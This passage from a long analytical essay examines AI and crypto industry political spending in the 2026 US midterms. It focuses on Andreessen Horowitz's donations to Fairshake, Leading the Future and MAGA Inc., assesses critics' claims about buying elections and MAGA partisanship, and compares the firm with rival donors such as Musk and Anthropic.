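Claypool's figure for Andreessen Horowitz is probably too low as well. He lists $50 million to Leading the Future and $1.65 million to the House Republicans' super PAC, but nothing to Fairshake, and suggests that the firm has "apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI. The Times's breakdown shows $47.5 million going to Fairshake, so the firm appears to have added AI to its political spending without giving up crypto. Claypool may have missed this money because he counted only donations from for-profit corporations, which made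 up $82 million of Fairshake's $135 million. The $47.5 million could be part of the remaining $53 million if the filings recorded it under the founders' names or in another form he didn't class as corporate.

These industries gave $175 million, only about a third of the $517 million, to the three super PACs that Claypool's phrase describes. MAGA Inc. received $120.6 million from corporations, more than any of the three, and $56.2 million of that came from crypto companies. Many businesses evidently still think giving to the president's own committee is the best way to get what they want. Their money raises the question of access more directly than Fairshake's does.

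Claypool's evidence for "discipline" consists mostly of what the committees say about themselves. Josh Vlasto, a strategist for both Fairshake and Leading the Future, promised an "aggressive, targeted strategy" to get pro-crypto voices heard in key races around the country. Leading the Future also says openly on its website that it supports "pro-AI candidates". These statements do not show that any lawmaker changed position.

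### Donations as an investment

In a video for the pro-labour news outlet More Perfect Union, Morrow and Mascorro said that because Andreessen is an investor, viewers should examine his political spending as an investment and ask what return he expects. They looked for the answer in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay that promises abundance through technology and lists its enemies. These include "risk management", "social responsibility", "corruption" and "regulatory capture", the takeover of a regulator by the industry it oversees. They agreed that corruption and regulatory capture were bad but doubted that Andreessen was the right person to fight them.

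A rough calculation shows why the comparison is persuasive. The firm manages over $100 billion, and $115.5 million is a little over 0.1 percent of that. If the firm keeps a fifth of any profit, a common share in venture capital, friendlier laws would repay the whole sum by raising the value of its investments about 0.6 percent. A one-in-ten chance of a 6 percent rise would be worth the same. At those odds, a donor could spend most of the money on races that were never close and still profit.

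This explains why the firm might spend so much without expecting to decide many elections, but it does not show that the firm received anything in return or that an official sold a decision. Any large industry with a stake in federal law could make the same calculation, and so could an investor who sincerely believed that strict AI rules would harm the country. The profit motive is still a good reason to check what the donors got.

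### What would count against each claim

The four kinds of "buying" need different evidence, and only some of them require the money to win races.

| What the money buys | Must it change who wins? | What would count against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes | Yes | Candidates with the money do no better than similar candidates without it |
| The choice of who can run | Yes, though the effect may come before anyone votes | Candidates who favour strict rules keep entering races, and raising enough to compete, where the networks spend |
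| Legislators' silence | No, but legislators must think it could | Members of both parties go on sponsoring AI and crypto rules after seeing a colleague attacked |
| Access to officials | No | Officials give comparable people who donated nothing the same meetings and appointments |

Intimidation still relies on elections to some extent. Fairshake could frighten people in 2026 because of the reputation it gained in 2024. Once a super PAC has that reputation, a large bank balance may be enough to intimidate people without much further spending. Sledge's 5 percent figure is therefore ambiguous. He reads the drop in spending as a retreat from an angry public, but a proponent of the intimidation argument could say that the networks had already delivered their warning in the primaries. Sledge's reading would be more plausible if legislators became more willing to propose AI rules after the spending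 fell.

The claim about access is the hardest to test. By June 2026, Masnick thought Trump was "shutting down AI", the opposite of what the donors said they had been promised. Techdirt presented this as proof that access had been the aim all along, but it could also be evidence that the money bought very little. If favourable decisions show that donors bought policy and unfavourable ones show that they only wanted access, no decision could count against the theory. It needs a prediction that could be wrong, for example that donors will keep getting meetings and jobs that equally qualified people do not, even while policy goes against them.

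Critics could object to the advertisements even if the money changed no result and influenced no official. The ones Koltai collected asked people to vote based on their view of Trump, while the donors who paid for them cared about AI law. A representative who wins that way learns nothing about what voters think of AI. The same objection applies to parties and unions, which also advertise on whatever subject works. The networks could answer it by campaigning openly for the policy they want, but they have little reason to, because AI is unpopular.

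## The firm's defence of its political spending

Before it gave most of the money, Andreessen Horowitz explained why it was entering politics. In *Politics and the Future*, a statement on the firm's website, Horowitz (2023) called the firm "non-partisan, one issue voters". He said it would support any candidate who wanted a future built on technology and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

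### One issue, either party

Horowitz supported some regulation. He thought that the internet rules of the 1990s had helped an industry grow while protecting consumers, but that misguided rules had ruined nuclear power and made climate change worse. He wanted crypto rules clear enough to remove bad actors. He thought AI systems should have to obey the law, but that the government should not regulate research methods or the amount of computing used to build a model. He also warned that outdated medical safety rules could harm more people than they saved.

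This gives the firm an answer to Scarborough's complaint about MAGA candidates. A donor who cares about one issue can support both a hard-line conservative like Barry Moore in Alabama and a Democrat like Ben McAdams in Utah, even though they disagree about nearly everything else.

Horowitz also promised that "every penny" would go to supporting like-minded candidates and opposing hostile ones. The gifts to the two industry networks fit that promise, but the $12.9 million for MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee, about 11 percent of the Times's total, fits it less well. Trump was not on the ballot in 2026, and the national committee supports Republican candidates regardless of their views on AI.

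The firm could reply that a president shapes technology policy more than any member of Congress does. The founders reasoned this way in a July 2024 video that Fortune (2024) reported on. Both said they had long been Democrats, and Horowitz said that "for little tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice". He expected many of his friends to be angry, and supporting Trump anyway is how a single-issue voter would behave. But a president also decides on deportations, tariffs and war, and donors who support him because of AI policy also help him pursue his policies on those issues.

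### Startups against large companies

"Little tech" is the founders' name for startups. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published eleven days before the video, argues that startups lead American technology, which supports the country's economy and military. Established companies have the customers, brands and money, and they can lobby for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. The founders blame this for slow productivity growth and high prices in health care, education and housing. They say startups need somebody to speak for them in Washington, where large companies already have a strong presence and startups do not.

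The worry about rules is reasonable, since a compulsory $2 million safety audit would hardly matter to Meta but could bankrupt a company that had raised $5 million. The founders' complaints about crypto enforcement also have support from Scott Alexander, a critic of their political spending who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and owns some crypto. He called the Biden administration's crypto policy "arbitrary and punitive" in a post where he warned that Andreessen would probably soon "own every politician".

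It is less clear that the money mainly defends small companies, since some very large companies are on the startups' side. Andreessen sits on the boards of Meta and Coinbase, according to *Marc Andreessen*, his profile on a16z's website. Alexander put Coinbase's value at $85 billion. Leading the Future's other main donors are the president of OpenAI and his wife, and Meta has spent heavily against state legislators who favour AI rules.

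The agenda also criticises regulators for stopping big companies from buying startups. Venture investors often make their profit from such sales, but each sale makes the big company bigger and removes a possible competitor. The interests of a startup's investors can therefore conflict with the competition that the founders praise. Morrow and Mascorro add that antitrust law, which restrains dominant companies, saved Andreessen's own company.

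Horowitz's objection to regulating computing has a similar problem. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued six weeks before the 2023 statement, used the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers had to report to the government. Almost every startup was below the threshold, and setting one is among the simplest ways to exempt small companies. The firm could argue that computing gets cheaper and that a fixed threshold would cover startups within a few years, but the threshold could be raised over time.

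A week after Horowitz's statement, Tech Policy Press described the political aim of techno-optimism, the outlook behind the statement, as keeping venture capital gains nearly untaxed and venture investments nearly unregulated. The agenda partly supports this, since it says a proposed tax on unrealised gains would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture industry. But it also calls for more high-skilled immigration, more nuclear power and military contracts for new companies. Those requests may well suit the firm's investments, but a wish for low taxes and few rules doesn't explain all of them.

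### The risk of falling behind

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, wrote on X that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with America's economic strength and national security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). The industry has since argued more specifically that 50 different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*).

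This argument has some merit. A company that offers one AI model across the country may have to build it to satisfy the strictest state, so a single legislature could set the rules for everyone. John O'Farrell, a former partner at the firm, also accepts part of the argument, writing that bad regulation could hobble AI and that politicians had made some ill-informed attempts to regulate technology.

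But supporters of stricter rules also say they want America to lead. Anthropic (2026) listed keeping the country ahead in AI among its reasons for its first gift to Public First's nonprofit, announced in February 2026. It favoured limits on exports of AI chips and opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. The two sides share McCune's goal but disagree about whether state rules would slow American companies enough to endanger it, and his warning doesn't settle that disagreement.

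The firm's record also complicates its case for a single national standard. As Quiroz-Gutierrez noted, the firm and OpenAI both supported a 2025 proposal to stop states from passing their own AI rules for ten years. The proposal would not have set a national standard to replace state rules, and the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties. The firm might have seen it as a way to give Congress time to write a standard, but ten years is a long time in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

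When Leading the Future launched, its two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said in a joint statement that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their side would be "the counterforce". If opponents of AI already dominate the debate, the donors can say they are balancing it. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, so this argument is close to a shared defence of both networks.

The opposing force had little campaign money in August 2025. Public First did not yet exist, and Alexander, who sympathises with the AI safety movement, wrote that autumn that the movement had "underperformed politically". Vlasto and Moffatt may have meant the researchers, advocacy groups and state legislators who were pressing for AI laws, who did have influence, but mostly through argument and ordinary lawmaking. By February 2026 Anthropic was making the same complaint about the other side, saying that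 "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards.

The counterforce statement came nine months before Scarborough accused AI and crypto donors of buying elections. It explains why the donors wanted to take part, but it doesn't address his objection that so few people were paying.

### Andreessen's view of money in politics

"If you think there's a lot of money in politics now," Andreessen said in 2000, "you haven't seen anything yet." *Andreessen Horowitz Becomes Top Political Spender in Midterm Cycle with $115.5 Million*, a summary on a news-feed site, shows that the Times used the remark to introduce its May 2026 analysis. The words alone don't show whether he meant them as a prediction, a warning or a boast.

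Andreessen's own giving in 2000 makes a neutral reading harder. Bustillo, in *The Sugar Daddies of Silicon Valley*, a Los Angeles Times article from that year's campaign, described him as one of the Democrats' "splashiest donors". He had written cheques for as much as $250,000 in soft money, meaning gifts to party committees that were exempt from the $1,000 limit on gifts to a candidate. He was among the top 20 individual donors of soft money, having been outside the top 100 two years earlier. He also belonged to a group of technology executives who advised Vice President Al Gore, and had watched a film with President Clinton in the White House cinema. Horowitz wrote in 2023 that the firm was getting involved in politics "for the first time", which was true of the firm, but Andreessen himself was already involved by 2000.

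Andreessen gave a much longer answer in January 2025, in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Marc Andreessen*). Fridman had asked how Elon Musk and Donald Trump could avoid being corrupted by power, not about the firm's donations. Andreessen replied that people used to think more money made politics more corrupt, but that they almost stopped discussing the subject after 2016, when Hillary Clinton outspent Trump three to one and lost. He added that Kamala Harris had raised and spent $1.5 billion, on top of what Joe Biden had spent, and had also lost. He concluded that "money doesn't win the political battles" and that voters "don't just listen to ads", but conceded that Musk had some power because of his money.

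The figure for Harris matches the one Mesa gives for her 15-week campaign. Andreessen said his estimate of about $3 billion for the whole Democratic effort was a guess. Even if all his numbers were right, they would show only that the bigger spender can lose. Clinton and Harris might have lost by more with less money. Presidential candidates are also the best-known people in American politics, and both sides have enough money to reach every voter. Advertising could matter much more in a House primary where most voters have never heard of the candidates, and the AI networks did most of their spending in such races.

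His view that money doesn't win elections also makes it hard to explain why the firm put more than $23 million into crypto super PACs less than three months before the interview. One possible answer is that money helps at the margin, or stops opponents from winning without a fight. Critics would answer that it instead makes politicians afraid of the firm or gives the firm access to them.

Later in the interview, while discussing newspaper columnists and chief executives, Andreessen suggested a rough test of power: "who can get who fired?" The test applies just as well to a donor network with a reputation for ending political careers. By that standard, Fairshake had power over legislators even if its advertisements decided few elections.

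He also said that "democracy is always everywhere fake" while explaining the political theorist Robert Michels's idea that a small elite always rules because only a minority can organise. Andreessen agreed with the idea, but he praised the American founders for building a system of representatives and checks around elite rule, and said he would not trade that system for another. He did not use the idea to defend political donations. It seems to conflict with his claim a few minutes earlier that voters "actually have a voice". He could reconcile the two by saying that voters choose which elite governs them, but then it matters a great deal who pays to decide what the choices are.

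He was also too quick to think that the public had lost interest. In a Politico poll that Mesa cited in October 2026, about 72 percent of Americans said there was too much money in politics.

### Legal, disclosed and small

Defenders can also point out that gifts of this size to super PACs are legal, and that the firm gave mainly through committees that name their donors. It would be unfair to treat this openness as evidence of guilt.

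Brunet (2026), in *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, studied the top 40 midterm donors since *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that freed corporations to spend on elections. The group now gives more money, supports Republicans more and is less transparent about its giving. The firm's super PAC gifts compare well on transparency because they are publicly disclosed, although Leading the Future's network also includes a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Crypto donors have surged while labour donors have disappeared from the list, which weakens the argument that every interest can pay to be heard.

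Another defence is that political spending is tiny. If money could buy elections, it seems strange that so few rich industries were trying to buy them, a puzzle Alexander first raised in a 2019 post called "Too Much Dark Money In Almonds". Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections, counting candidates, parties, PACs and small donors, and about $12 billion on almonds that year. The oil industry had strong views about government and revenue of around $500 billion a year. It could have spent 2 percent of that, or $10 billion, which is twice the total spent on the 2018 elections.

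Alexander returned to the comparison after Leading the Future launched and drew the more worrying conclusion that, because nobody had spent very much, one industry willing to do so could dominate. In 2024 AIPAC, then the most effective single-issue group, raised $87 million and the real estate group that usually came next raised $20 million, while Fairshake raised $260 million. Alexander thought this had "basically worked" for crypto and expected Andreessen to repeat it with AI. He admitted he still didn't know why oil, arms and defence companies had never tried the same thing.

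Part of Alexander's forecast was wrong. He wrote that Leading the Future was starting with $200 million, which would have given it twice as much money as AIPAC. Its lead committee reported raising $75.1 million, less than AIPAC's 2024 total. He also credited Greg Brockman with $50 million, twice what Brockman and his wife gave. The forecast relied on promised money that never appeared in the committee's filings.

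Mesa reported a projection that advertising alone would total $11.6 billion in the 2026 midterms. The firm's $115.5 million equals about 1 percent of that, and the $526.6 million that White traced to the crypto and AI industries equals about 4.5 percent. These shares are small, but donors can concentrate their money in particular races, so a national percentage is a poor guide to the effect on any one of them. According to Sledge, the two rival AI networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one House candidate in Manhattan, Alex Bores.

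Alexander also saw some hope in the small totals. If a thousand supporters of AI safety each gave candidates the $7,000 maximum, they would raise $7 million. Candidates value such gifts more than the same amount spent by a super PAC. He asked readers to start by donating to Bores, who had entered the race that day.

### Public First and Anthropic's gifts

The opposing side soon had far more than that. Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. Strategists from both parties founded and lead its nonprofit, Public First Action. Its allied super PACs are split by party like Fairshake's, as Axios noted in *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Emily Wilkins of CNBC reported in *Anthropic gives $20 million to group pushing for AI regulations* (2026) that the group planned to back 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races.

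Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In the July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate", whether federal, state or local. In the February announcement, it had mentioned public education but not a ban on election spending. Some readers took the first gift as campaign money, including Bloomberg Government, which headlined its report *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Stan had mentioned the limit twelve days before the July announcement.

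If the nonprofit honours the limit, Anthropic's $40 million did not pay for the advertisements that helped Valerie Foushee or Bores. The $50 million that the firm and its founders gave to Leading the Future, by contrast, could be spent directly on campaign advertising. But Anthropic's gifts could still have helped the campaigns indirectly. Money for education can free other donors' money for elections. A nonprofit of this type is also not allowed to make elections its main activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it can spend on candidates. Outsiders cannot easily check how much either effect mattered.

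Other money linked to Anthropic can go to campaigns. Sledge reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First network. In April the company set up AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

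Anthropic also has a commercial stake in AI law, and the founders' argument about large companies writing rules for their own benefit could apply to it. Anthropic answered in February that its proposals would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and that transparency rules should cover only developers of the most powerful models. By July it was also asking for independent evaluation, civil penalties and a way for government to block dangerous models. Rules like these would cost Anthropic money, but they could make it harder for a new company to catch up. They would have little effect on startups that build products on another company's model.

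Public First Action said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organisers credited a backlash against pro-AI super PACs. Anthropic had given only its first $20 million by then, so about three-quarters of the money must have come from others. If the organisers are right about the backlash, Leading the Future's spending helped its opponents raise money. Axios suggested that the donations could blunt the pro-AI groups' influence, but they also put more money into politics.

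Both sides spent heavily in the Bores race. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. If that was all Leading the Future's network spent for or against Bores, Public First's side spent about $13 million supporting him, and he still lost. Andreessen could cite this as evidence that the bigger spender doesn't always win. It was also a poor result for Alexander, who had hoped that heavy support for Bores would reassure other legislators who feared the industry. They may have been glad to learn that they would get help, but they also saw that it might not be enough.

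Rival spending helps people who have no money in the contest even less. Voters in Manhattan got twice as many advertisements, few of them about AI, and O'Farrell objected to both sides' money for this reason. Partisan billionaires such as George Soros may help their party win in November, but their donations don't counter a crypto super PAC that backs one Democrat over another in a primary. The defence that the other side has money too is weakest for crypto, because supporters of stricter crypto rules have no network to match Fairshake.

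## Is the firm the largest donor, and does its money go to MAGA candidates?

Andreessen Horowitz had made nearly all of its midterm donations by the time Joe Scarborough called the firm and its founders "the largest contributors in American politics". By mid-October they had added less than $1 million to the $115.5 million the Times had counted in May, and they lost first place because other donors kept giving.

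### The ranking from May to the election

The firm was still the largest donor in late August, when the Times published a list of the top 20, which RecentlyHeard reposted. It ranked fourth in the last filings before the election, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026).

| Donor | May | Late August | To 14 October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
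| Elon Musk | $85 million | $90.5 million | $445.6 million |
| Richard and Elizabeth Uihlein, Midwestern industrialists | not in the May top four | $70 million | $150 million |
| One Nation, nonprofit arm of the Senate Republicans' main super PAC | not in the May top four | $75.7 million | $137.9 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | $115.5 million | $115.3 million | $116.4 million |
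| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $93.8 million | $110.4 million |
| George and Alex Soros | $102.9 million | $103.7 million | $103.4 million |

The slight falls in two of the rows probably reflect refunds or small differences in counting.

Musk's giving rose suddenly. ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported on 12 October that he had given more than $276 million since July. One of those gifts, $158 million to the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, was larger than everything the firm had given. Because donations appear in filings only after a delay, Musk may have passed the firm weeks before anyone outside his circle knew.

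Reports of Musk's final total vary because they cover different things. The $445.6 million figure comes from federal filings that run only to 14 October. The Times reached $474 million by adding state records, but Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I’ve done enough’*, noted that that figure still left out his dark money gifts and the last three weeks of federal donations. After the post-election filings, Bloomberg put the total at $486 million, including $41 million from the final days, according to Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026).

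So Scarborough was right on 20 May if he meant the largest disclosed donor of the 2026 cycle, but already wrong if he meant the largest in American politics in general. Musk had spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 election, when the firm and its founders gave about $63 million. Over the two cycles, he had given about twice as much as they had, even before his spending in the summer and autumn of 2026.

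### Who counts as one donor

The Times counts the firm and its founders as one donor, and does the same with the Soroses and the Uihleins. Splitting all three groups would have changed the leader in August. Yass would have come first, unless George Soros had personally given more than $93.8 million of his family's total. Andreessen and Horowitz would have had about $58 million each, behind Yass, Musk, One Nation and the Republican donor Miriam Adelson, who had given $67.6 million.

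A different count put Musk first. Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, looked at donations by billionaires and their families in filings up to 1 March and found that Musk was the biggest individual donor, at almost $71 million (Lake, 2026, *Money usually wins elections*). The Times, using filings that ran only one month longer, put the firm first.

It still makes more sense to count the founders' gifts together as the firm's than to count them separately. Citation Needed lists equal gifts from the two founders to Leading the Future on the same two days, which indicates that they are acting together. Their crypto giving seems to work the same way. Follow the Crypto's *Ben Horowitz* lists $11.9 million from him to Fairshake in December 2025, just under half of the $24 million that Axios described as the firm's gift.

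The legal labels are less helpful because sources apply them differently. Transformer records the whole $50 million for Leading the Future as individual donations and warns that such gifts may not reflect the company's views. Claypool's report for Public Citizen counts the same $50 million as corporate money, so the two give very different figures for how much companies were spending on AI politics.

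The firm's place in the October ranking also depends on the starting date. The Times's count for Musk began on 1 January 2025, but its count for the firm included more than $23 million given the day after the 2024 election. Without that money, the firm's total would be about $93 million, and it would drop from fourth to eighth if the other donors' totals stayed the same.

### What undisclosed money hides

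Three of the eight largest donors in October were nonprofits that can keep their own donors secret. They were One Nation; Majority Forward, which is tied to the Senate Democrats' main super PAC and gave $104 million; and Majority Forward's House counterpart, which gave $97.2 million. Together they gave about $339 million. Someone who gave $120 million to One Nation would have outranked the firm without appearing on any list of donors.

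The firm's own total may be too low for the same reason, since it could have given anything from nothing to a large sum to Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. Hidden money could therefore have made the firm's true rank in May higher or lower.

### Gifts with no party label

Scarborough also said the firm was "piling all their money toward MAGA candidates". Little of the money was partisan, judging only by the recipients' names. About 84 percent of the May total went to the two industry networks, and about 11 percent went to MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee. A few smaller gifts to other Republican committees bring the openly Republican share to roughly 13 percent.

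Of the $505.6 million that crypto and AI donors had contributed by October, White classed 57 percent as non-partisan or unknown and 38 percent as Republican, which leaves about 5 percent for Democrats. The Times labelled Andreessen and Horowitz "Republican" on its August list. Judging between these descriptions requires looking at the candidates the networks paid to help, because a non-partisan network can still spend most of its money on one side.

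### Leading the Future split its money evenly

By Citation Needed's count, the AI network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. The other $8.2 million went to attacks on Alex Bores, which helped his opponents in Manhattan's Democratic primary. In total, the network spent half its money in each party's contests.

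The lead committee seems to have aimed for that balance. In the Bellingcat investigation, Koltai found that it had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican one. She found the advertisements in Google's public archive and used FEC filings to trace their sponsors to their funders.

Her two contrasting advertisements, one for Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior" and one for Ben McAdams in Utah as an opponent of MAGA, show why a viewer could easily misjudge the network's overall spending. The network spent more on McAdams ($1.1 million) than on Gober ($748,000), according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a page on a website that compiles FEC filings.

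The Gober advertisement is some evidence for Scarborough's claim, since the firm's money helped promote a candidate as loyal to Trump. But a donor who wanted only such candidates in Congress would not have paid for the Utah advertisement. Together, the two advertisements fit better with the firm's description of itself as a one-issue donor.

Figures for the whole AI industry would make the firm look more Democratic than it is. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) found that AI super PACs, including the rival network Public First, had spent $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Excluding Leading the Future, AI groups spent about $31 million helping Democrats and $10 million helping Republicans, so the industry's Democratic lean came from the firm's opponents.

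### Fairshake turned Republican in the autumn

The crypto network leaned much further to one side. PaidForPolitics' *Crypto*, which covers spending through 11 November, gives $105 million for Defend American Jobs, the Republican arm, and $30.3 million for Protect Progress, the Democratic arm. The lead committee spent another $19.4 million, which needs dividing by hand:

- About $13.4 million went against three Democrats in the Illinois primaries, most of it against Juliana Stratton, who was running for the Senate.
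- About $3 million supported three Democratic members of the House.
- About $3 million supported three Republican members.

The last two items match Fairshake's announcement that three members from each party would get $1 million (Mueller and Wu, 2026, *Crypto PACs' House targets raise eyebrows*). The totals are about $108 million on the Republican side and $46.7 million on the Democratic side, or 70 percent Republican.

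The timing of the spending matters because Scarborough's claim was about primaries. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) attributes $72.5 million of Defend American Jobs' spending to general-election races, so roughly $32.5 million went to Republican primaries. White's *Protect Progress* counted $24 million in contests between Democrats by late summer. Adding the Illinois money brings that total to at least $37.4 million.

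| Fairshake network | Helping Republicans | In Democratic contests or helping Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primaries | $32.5 million | $37.4 million |
| General election | $75.5 million | $9.3 million |
| Total | $108.0 million | $46.7 million |

The two trackers have different cut-off dates, so a few million dollars may belong in another row, but that would not change the pattern. Fairshake spent slightly more on Democratic primaries than on Republican ones, then spent almost nine-tenths of its general-election money backing Republicans. Scarborough's claim was wrong about the primary season he was describing, but it would have been much closer to the truth six months later.

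Two Senate races account for most of the change. Figures in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) imply that Fairshake spent about $56 million on Sherrod Brown's race in Ohio. It spent another $13.5 million in Nebraska against Dan Osborn, an independent challenging the Republican Pete Ricketts. Outside those two races, the network spent about $38 million on the Republican side, less than on the Democratic side.

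Fairshake can justify each of these choices on crypto grounds. Brown is an old opponent of the industry, and Ricketts sits on the Senate committee that handles banking law. But the network gave Democrats much less help in general elections than it had before. In 2024 it spent about $10 million each to help Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate seats, White notes, while in 2026 no Democrat got more than about $1 million in a general election. The Democrats who got the most were House members in safe or likely seats, who had voted for the industry's main bills.

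Counting candidates instead of dollars hides this. Fairshake's October list of House candidates had 19 Republicans and 13 Democrats, which looks fairly balanced, but sceptics pointed out to Mueller and Wu that more of the Republicans were in difficult races.

### An estimate for the firm's money

Each network pools its donors' gifts, so the filings don't show which candidates a particular donor's money helped. The estimate here assumes that a network spends every donor's money in the same proportions. If 70 percent of Fairshake's spending helped Republicans, for example, the estimate counts 70 percent of the firm's gift to Fairshake as helping Republicans.

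| Recipient | Firm's gifts | Republican share | Republican amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | $50.0 million | 50% | $25.0 million |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million | 70% | $33.2 million |
| MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee | $12.9 million | 100% | $12.9 million |
| Everything else | $5.1 million | about 50% | about $2.5 million |
| Total | $115.5 million | about 64% | about $73.6 million |

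For the last category, Follow the Crypto's April snapshot shows about $2.5 million going to the super PACs and campaign committees of congressional Republicans. Even if all $5.1 million had gone to Republicans, their overall share would rise only to 66 percent.

How attacks in Democratic primaries are treated makes a bigger difference. The estimate counts them as support for Democrats, because another Democrat gained from them. Someone could fairly object that the $8.2 million spent attacking Bores did not help the Democratic Party. Leaving out such attacks and splitting the gifts in proportion to the networks' remaining spending gives a Republican share of about 73 percent.

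The Republican share of the firm's total is lower, about 52 percent, when estimated only from the networks' spending pattern in the primaries. American Mission accounted for about 45 percent of the spending by Leading the Future's two main arms, most of which came before the general election, and Republicans received about 46 percent of Fairshake's primary money. The 52 percent estimate is far below "all", and it is the better comparison for what Scarborough could have known in May.

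The assumption of equal proportions could also be wrong. Both networks had unspent money at the election, and they may use it differently in the next cycle. The founders may also have known, when they gave, how the managers planned to divide the money. The pooled average understates how Republican the two men's aims were if they mainly wanted to beat Brown, and overstates it if they wanted a friendlier Democratic Party.

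### Republican and MAGA are different things

Even the 64 percent figure measures help for Republicans in general, while Scarborough referred to MAGA candidates, for whom there is no agreed list. Ads from his own side presented Gober as a MAGA candidate, and ads for Barry Moore of Alabama, whom Trump endorsed, did the same. Others on the crypto list, such as Ricketts, were sitting members of Congress on committees that matter to the crypto industry.

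The networks did not always back the same candidates as the other large donors on the right. In Kentucky's Republican Senate primary, Defend American Jobs spent $7.2 million supporting Andy Barr, while Musk gave $10 million to a super PAC backing his rival, Nate Morris.

Of the firm's gifts, the $12 million to MAGA Inc. best fits Scarborough's words. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* reports that the committee spent $34.5 million against congressional candidates, all Democrats, and $9.6 million for candidates, all Republicans. Together that is about a tenth of the $449.4 million it raised, so relatively little of the firm's gift may have gone into the committee's own advertising in 2026 races. The gift still helped build a large fund for Trump's allies.

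A stronger argument for Scarborough's view is that Republicans needed seats like Ohio's to keep the Senate, and a Republican Senate would have helped Trump whatever its members thought about crypto. Fairshake's spending there would have helped him almost as much as a loyal supporter's, even though Fairshake had its own reasons for it. By this reasoning, the party split of Fairshake's spending on the November races matters more than the split over the whole cycle, and its November spending overwhelmingly favored Republicans.

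The firm is still less one-sided than most other very rich donors. Americans for Tax Fairness found that the 50 biggest-spending billionaire families had sent 79 percent of their money to Republican candidates and conservative groups. The Washington Post counted $880 million from Republican-leaning donors in the first half of 2026 and $290 million from Democratic-leaning ones, so about three-quarters came from Republican-leaning donors. Lake reports both figures.

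These comparisons are rough. The Post sorted donors by partisan lean, which can credit a whole gift to one party even when the recipient supports both. Americans for Tax Fairness looked at where the money went, but its count ended before most of the campaign.

Musk fits Scarborough's description much better than the firm does. The groups that received most of his money all supported Republicans, and by the Times's count, he spent about $212 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Texas Senate candidate Trump campaigned for.

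## Does the spending decide who wins?

The candidate with more money usually wins. According to Lake, OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political donations, found that the higher-spending candidate wins more than 90 percent of House races and about 80 percent of Senate races. But Ken Paxton lost the Texas Senate race to the Democrat James Talarico despite Elon Musk's $212 million. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson, two billionaires who ran for office themselves, lost on the same day.

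### Why the bigger spender usually wins

Most House seats are safe for one party. Donors who want an ally in Congress give to the likely winner, while challengers with no chance struggle to raise anything. Christopher Lee, who used to work for the House Democrats' campaign committee, told Lake that the 90 percent figure "mostly measures how good the professional class is at picking winners".

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 390 of the 435 House seats are safe, and the favourite raises more money and wins in each. Suppose the other 45 races are coin tosses that money cannot affect. Bigger spenders would still win about 412 seats, or 95 percent, even though money changed no votes.

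Comparing spenders with non-spenders can make money look less powerful than it is, as well as more powerful. Members of Congress at risk of losing raise and spend more than those in safe seats. In the 1970s the political scientist Gary Jacobson found that incumbents who spent more tended to do worse, presumably because they were spending to avoid defeat.

The OpenSecrets figure also compares candidates' own campaigns, while Andreessen Horowitz gives mostly to super PACs, which often spend in a race alongside or against other outside groups. The figure would therefore be a poor guide to the firm's influence even without the causal problem.

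### What better studies found

The economist Steven Levitt avoided part of the problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) by studying House elections between 1972 and 1990 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. A candidate's charm and a district's party loyalties stay roughly the same from one contest to the next, so Levitt could compare the change in each side's spending with the change in its vote, leaving out whatever had made one candidate stronger from the start.

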